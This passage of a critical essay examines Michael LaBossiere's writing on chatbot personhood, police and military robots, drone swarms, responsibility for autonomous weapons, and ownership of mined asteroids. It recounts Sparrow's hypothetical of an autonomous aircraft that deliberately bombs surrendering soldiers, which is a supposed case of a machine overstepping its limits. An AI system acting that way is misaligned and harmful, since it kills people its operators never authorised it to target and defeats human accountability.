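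*Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, gives a good explanation of why chatbots talk about their feelings. They learned from enormous amounts of human writing about feelings, so they needn't be conscious or trying to deceive anyone. Children also learn the word "pain" from other people, but they scream in pain long before they know the word. If a robot that had never encountered human language began to describe an inner life, that would be much stronger evidence of consciousness than the same words from a chatbot.

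LaBossiere doesn't think current machines are people. In an essay on AI art from around late 2024, he says there isn't adequate evidence that AI systems feel anything, although they can appear to. In the slavery essay, he says that machines can't yet consistently match the abilities of "a known person, namely me". In an early 2026 essay, about a year after Jones and Bergen's result, he still expected the sexbots of the near future to be objects unless there was a sudden breakthrough in AI. That essay also sets out the Cartesian test, but it doesn't mention that chatbots had passed Turing's version.

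In the essay on cheating, though, he qualifies the test, saying there might be good reasons to test for emotions and self-awareness as well as language. For practical purposes, he would accept a sexbot as a person if its behaviour would qualify a human as one. That standard is broader than the ability to talk, which may be why he doesn't count chatbots as people. But he doesn't say which behaviour they lack. A paralysed woman who could communicate only by typing would still be a person, and chatbots communicate well in text.

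The extra tests would also be hard to design. Schwitzgebel (2026) has a chapter in *AI and Consciousness* on ten features that are only "possibly" essential to consciousness, so it isn't clear what a tester should look for. LaBossiere thinks emotions are harder to test for than intelligence, because actors and sociopaths can fake them. He thinks nobody can fake intelligence in the same way, since someone who repeatedly "fakes" repairing cars successfully can repair cars.

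Another of his essays, on automation, counts against that comparison. He describes call-centre workers who do skilled work without having the skill, by following a script written by experts. He compares them to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. If people can do skilled work just by following a script, a chatbot's fluent answers may not show that it understands them.

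If talking is enough to make something a person, LaBossiere should probably say that some chatbots are already people and that the companies selling them are slaveholders. If self-awareness is also required, he needs a way to detect it, but his reply about other minds depends on there being no way to do so.

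## What do the essays say about killbots and asteroid mining?

The book's title mentions killbots and its description mentions asteroid mining, but the evidence of what LaBossiere argues about them comes from his blog rather than the book. The blog is a weaker guide to these topics than to sexbots, because most of the relevant posts were written too late to be in a 2014 book. His essay on autonomous weapons responds to an open letter from July 2015. One essay on asteroid mining mentions the US Space Force, which was created in December 2019, and another discusses a law that President Obama signed in November 2015. Earlier versions of any of these essays may exist.

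The earliest trace of LaBossiere's interest in military machines is from 2012, when, according to a later post of his, he wrote about cyborg beetles. Two engineers, Maharbiz and Sato, had wired electronics into a beetle's muscles and nervous system so that an operator could steer it in flight. In the later post, LaBossiere imagines armies using swarms of these beetles to find enemy soldiers in a city. He worries that rats, dogs and eventually humans would be next, though he adds that people could stop before then. The beetles would suit the book, but nothing confirms that it includes them.

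### The robot in Dallas

In 2016, after someone murdered five police officers at a protest in Dallas, the police used a remotely operated robot to carry a bomb to a suspect and kill him. LaBossiere wrote about this at the time and later revised the essay. He thinks this was ethically much the same as shooting the man, since humans made the decision and steered the robot.

He then takes up the philosopher Keith Abney's point that if the police can send a robot to kill a suspect, they can send one to subdue him. Officers may normally use lethal force to protect themselves or others, but an officer operating a robot remotely is in no danger, and the robot is only property. So killing by robot is often harder to justify than killing by gun. LaBossiere allows exceptions, such as a hostage-taker who would probably kill someone while the robot was trying to grab him.

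This is a good argument, but much of it doesn't apply to war. As LaBossiere says, the police are supposed to deliver suspects for trial, whereas soldiers are sent to defeat an enemy, and soldiers are often permitted to kill people who aren't threatening them at that moment.

### Should there be a ban?

The 2015 letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technology. Its signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" and warned that an arms race would put cheap, mass-produced weapons in the hands of terrorists, warlords and dictators. LaBossiere respects their position but thinks they are mistaken.

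His main reply is that such people already do these things with the weapons they have, and rarely struggle to find humans willing to help. They could also make their own robots, for example by loading a self-driving car with explosives. He does take the "Walmart" warlord seriously, who buys a cheap robot army because he could never have raised a human one. He also accepts that a ban might save lives by making things harder for people like this. He calls that a reasonable reply but doesn't answer it.

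A dictator who relies on human soldiers has to pay them and keep them loyal, and some of them will desert or refuse to fire on a crowd. Even if he can always find enough willing killers, needing them limits what he can do, and a robot army would remove that limit.

The letter also points out that scientists have supported bans on weapons from their own fields. LaBossiere objects that nerve gas and nuclear bombs kill everyone in an area, while most proposed autonomous weapons are meant to be precise. But the letter's examples include blinding laser weapons, which were banned even though a soldier can aim them at one person. It is also unclear how precise killbots would be. In an essay on robot police, LaBossiere himself says it would be very difficult for a machine to tell a real fight from children playing cops and robbers.

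He is more persuasive in answering the letter's warning that AI weapons could turn the public against AI in general. People fly in planes and use GPS without minding their military uses. Vaccines and genetically modified crops have met fierce opposition even though they aren't weapons. He ends by promising another essay in favour of AI weapons. The campaign for a ban continues. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) calls on states to conclude a binding treaty against autonomous weapons that target people.

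### Does a swarm raise a new moral question?

LaBossiere's essay *Swarms* starts from strategy games like *StarCraft*, in which a player can overwhelm a few expensive units with many cheap ones. He argues that if $12,000 worth of drones can bring down a $12 million fighter jet, the side with the drones has a decent chance of winning. His defence also comes from games. Dungeons & Dragons players throw fireballs at swarms, and an army could similarly use batteries of automatic shotguns or missiles that spray ball bearings. The essay's joke that "Uber comparisons are now mandatory" suggests a first draft from the mid-2010s.

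LaBossiere worries that the control software will spread through hacking, theft or sale. Terrorists could then replace a few suicide bombers with swarms of explosive drones that hunt for targets in cities. He responds that every weapon spreads eventually, so the usual ethics of weapon development applies.

He also claims that the number of drones used in an assassination does not affect whether it is right or wrong. He says the same about autonomous killbots.

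This works for someone who thinks it is always wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill, since using a thousand such machines is then wrong for the same reason as using one. But whether an attack is right usually depends partly on how much harm it will do to bystanders compared with what it achieves. Suppose that one drone in a thousand attacks the wrong person. A commander who sends a single drone to destroy a missile launcher is taking a small risk. If he releases 20,000 over a city to destroy the same launcher, he should expect about twenty wrong attacks. The same moral question may well have a different answer in the second case.

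Low cost matters in a similar way because it lets more people kill, and kill more often, even though it doesn't make any particular killing worse. LaBossiere's own fear about terrorists depends on low cost having this effect.

Control is a bigger problem for LaBossiere's claim. One person can steer one drone and decide when it fires, but nobody can carefully approve a thousand targets at once. He also notes that an enemy could jam the link to a remotely controlled swarm and that autonomous drones would be less vulnerable. That gives an army a strong reason to make the drones autonomous, so a swarm that starts under human control may not stay under it.

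An autonomous swarm can also go wrong in ways that a single drone can't. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* notes the concern that interactions within a swarm, or between several swarms, make unpredictable events more likely and could escalate a conflict. LaBossiere comes close to this concern when he says a swarm might be more likely to develop "a rogue hive mind", but he then adds "Or perhaps not." The joke makes the danger sound more far-fetched than it is, because simple machines that react to one another could do something nobody planned without having a mind.

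### Who is to blame when a killbot commits a war crime?

Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* argues that if people can't know what an autonomous weapon will attack, nobody can be held responsible for the deaths. The best-known version of this argument, in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), predates LaBossiere's book. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft does this deliberately, not because of a malfunction. Perhaps it decided that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it wanted revenge for robot comrades. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

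Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers built a machine that learns from experience and revises its own aims, so its later choices aren't really theirs. The officer who sent it didn't choose this target and couldn't have predicted that the machine would. The more autonomous the weapon is, the weaker the case for blaming any of these people. Blaming the machine makes little sense either, since it is hard to see how anyone could punish it.

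Sparrow thinks this rules out such weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the people killed in it. He says that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He objects to anti-personnel mines for the same reason, since nobody decides which people they will kill. LaBossiere also mentions the land mine as a real but "stupid" autonomous weapon, but he doesn't ask whether a smarter one would have the same fault.

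Requiring a human to approve every attack is an obvious solution, and Sparrow agrees that it would work for a while. But the military reasons for building autonomous weapons are also reasons to let them choose their targets, and because battles are getting faster, waiting for human approval will increasingly be a disadvantage.

Other philosophers deny that this gap exists. According to the Prindle Institute, the technology ethicist Steven Umbrello argues that the robot is never solely at fault, because commanders and designers are always behind it. *Just War and Robots' Killings* accepts Sparrow's assumption that saving the most lives doesn't settle the matter, but still argues that it can be permissible for robots to kill.

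LaBossiere doesn't address responsibility in his reply to the letter or in *Swarms*, but his other essays suggest an answer. If a killbot could really talk, he would count it as a person, so presumably it could take the blame itself. Any other killbot would be property, like the robot in Dallas, and whoever sent it would be responsible, just as someone who fires a gun is. Sparrow would reply that advanced weapons will probably fall into a "grey area", too independent for us to blame their users and not enough like us to take the blame themselves.

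LaBossiere's answer seems mostly right for weapons that are clearly tools. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a crowd is to blame for the bites, even though he didn't choose the victims. But he is guilty of recklessness, not of deliberately attacking someone. In Sparrow's case, a court might convict the officer of recklessness, but it could convict nobody of deciding to kill men who were surrendering.

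Sparrow qualifies his position in a later paper, *Robots and respect*. He says the strongest argument that these weapons disrespect the enemy depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a tool people use to kill, what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention. He thinks that is still enough to justify a ban.

### Who owns an asteroid?

LaBossiere's essay on the ethics of space mining, probably the one in his 2025 collection, begins with water, which is cheap on Earth but very expensive to launch. People in space would need it to drink and to make fuel. Mining has done terrible damage on Earth, but mining an asteroid wouldn't ruin an ecosystem or poison neighbours. He doesn't think a lifeless rock can have rights, so anyone who objects to mining it has to explain why, but it is harder to decide who may take it.

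LaBossiere draws on the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who thought God gave the world to everyone in common. Locke argued that a person owns his own labour, so when he works on something unowned he has "joined to it something that is his own" (quoted in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Property in space*). LaBossiere imagines a company, Mike's Space Mining, that builds a robot ship and sends it to an asteroid. The water and metal were useless while they drifted through space in a rock, so the company seems to have earned them.

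LaBossiere is too generous to miners when he says in *Owning Asteroids* (2026), posted on 20 March, that on Locke's view the whole asteroid would belong to those who had started work on it. *John Locke on How Things That Are No One's Property Become Someone's* (2017) points out that a company mining a small part of an asteroid has left the rest in the commons. Locke's own example is an apple, and picking one doesn't give anyone the tree. The 2015 US law is closer to this than LaBossiere's reading is, since the clause he quotes gives miners the resources they obtain and doesn't mention the asteroid itself.

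Locke also requires people to leave "as much and as good" for others when they take something. LaBossiere expects the first miners to reply that they did the work or put up the money, and that everyone else is free to try. One of his two answers is that the miners depend on centuries of civilisation and owe something back. This is true, but it is equally true of a bakery, so it is a better argument for taxing miners than for any special rule for space.

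His other answer is that being first in line at a buffet doesn't entitle anyone to eat everything, or to take the leftovers and sell them to the people behind. LaBossiere responds to the objection that space is enormous and there will always be more by saying that what matters is how much people can reach. Telling a hungry guest that "there are other buffets out there" doesn't help. A reader commented under the essay that a glutton's eating is his own business, but it also affects the people still waiting for food. A better objection is that the first miners might make the technology cheaper and so leave latecomers better off. That is an empirical question, and LaBossiere is sceptical that the profits would "trickle down".

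*Owning Asteroids* repeats the buffet analogy and the argument about a debt to civilisation, and adds a discussion of space law and Thomas Hobbes. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives no state sovereignty in space, but LaBossiere thinks it leaves room for private ownership. Hobbes argues that without an authority everyone has a right to everything, which in practice means whatever they can defend, and that this leads to war. His remedy is a sovereign, but LaBossiere expects that in space this would replace a fight among miners with a struggle among nations, perhaps an economic one.

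In another essay, LaBossiere returns to the dangers for people on Earth. It might be cheaper to move an asteroid close to Earth than to send ships back and forth, but then it could fall on a city. A government could also drop one deliberately, without radioactive fallout, and call it an accident. Even ordinary cargo could kill people if it landed in the wrong place. He suggests backup parachutes, smaller loads and landing zones far from towns, but he expects companies to cut corners on all of them.

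LaBossiere says accidents and misuse of asteroid mining are "guaranteed", yet he still wants careful regulation. This is hard to reconcile with his reply to the 2015 letter, where he treats the fact that warlords will find some way to kill people as a reason against a ban. Asteroid mining has peaceful benefits that killbots lack, which is a reason to regulate it instead of banning it, but not a reason to be more relaxed about killbots.

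LaBossiere ends *Owning Asteroids* by remarking that, on a pessimistic view, "we already have all the moral and legal tools we need" and only have to add the word "space". He means that people will reuse their old excuses for selfishness, but he also relies on old ideas himself, much as he used Kant for sexbots. These ideas suit asteroids well, because Hobbes and Locke were already writing about plentiful resources with no authority over them. They are less adequate for killbots, because the usual ethics of weapons assumes that a person decides whom to attack, and with an autonomous weapon there may be no such person.
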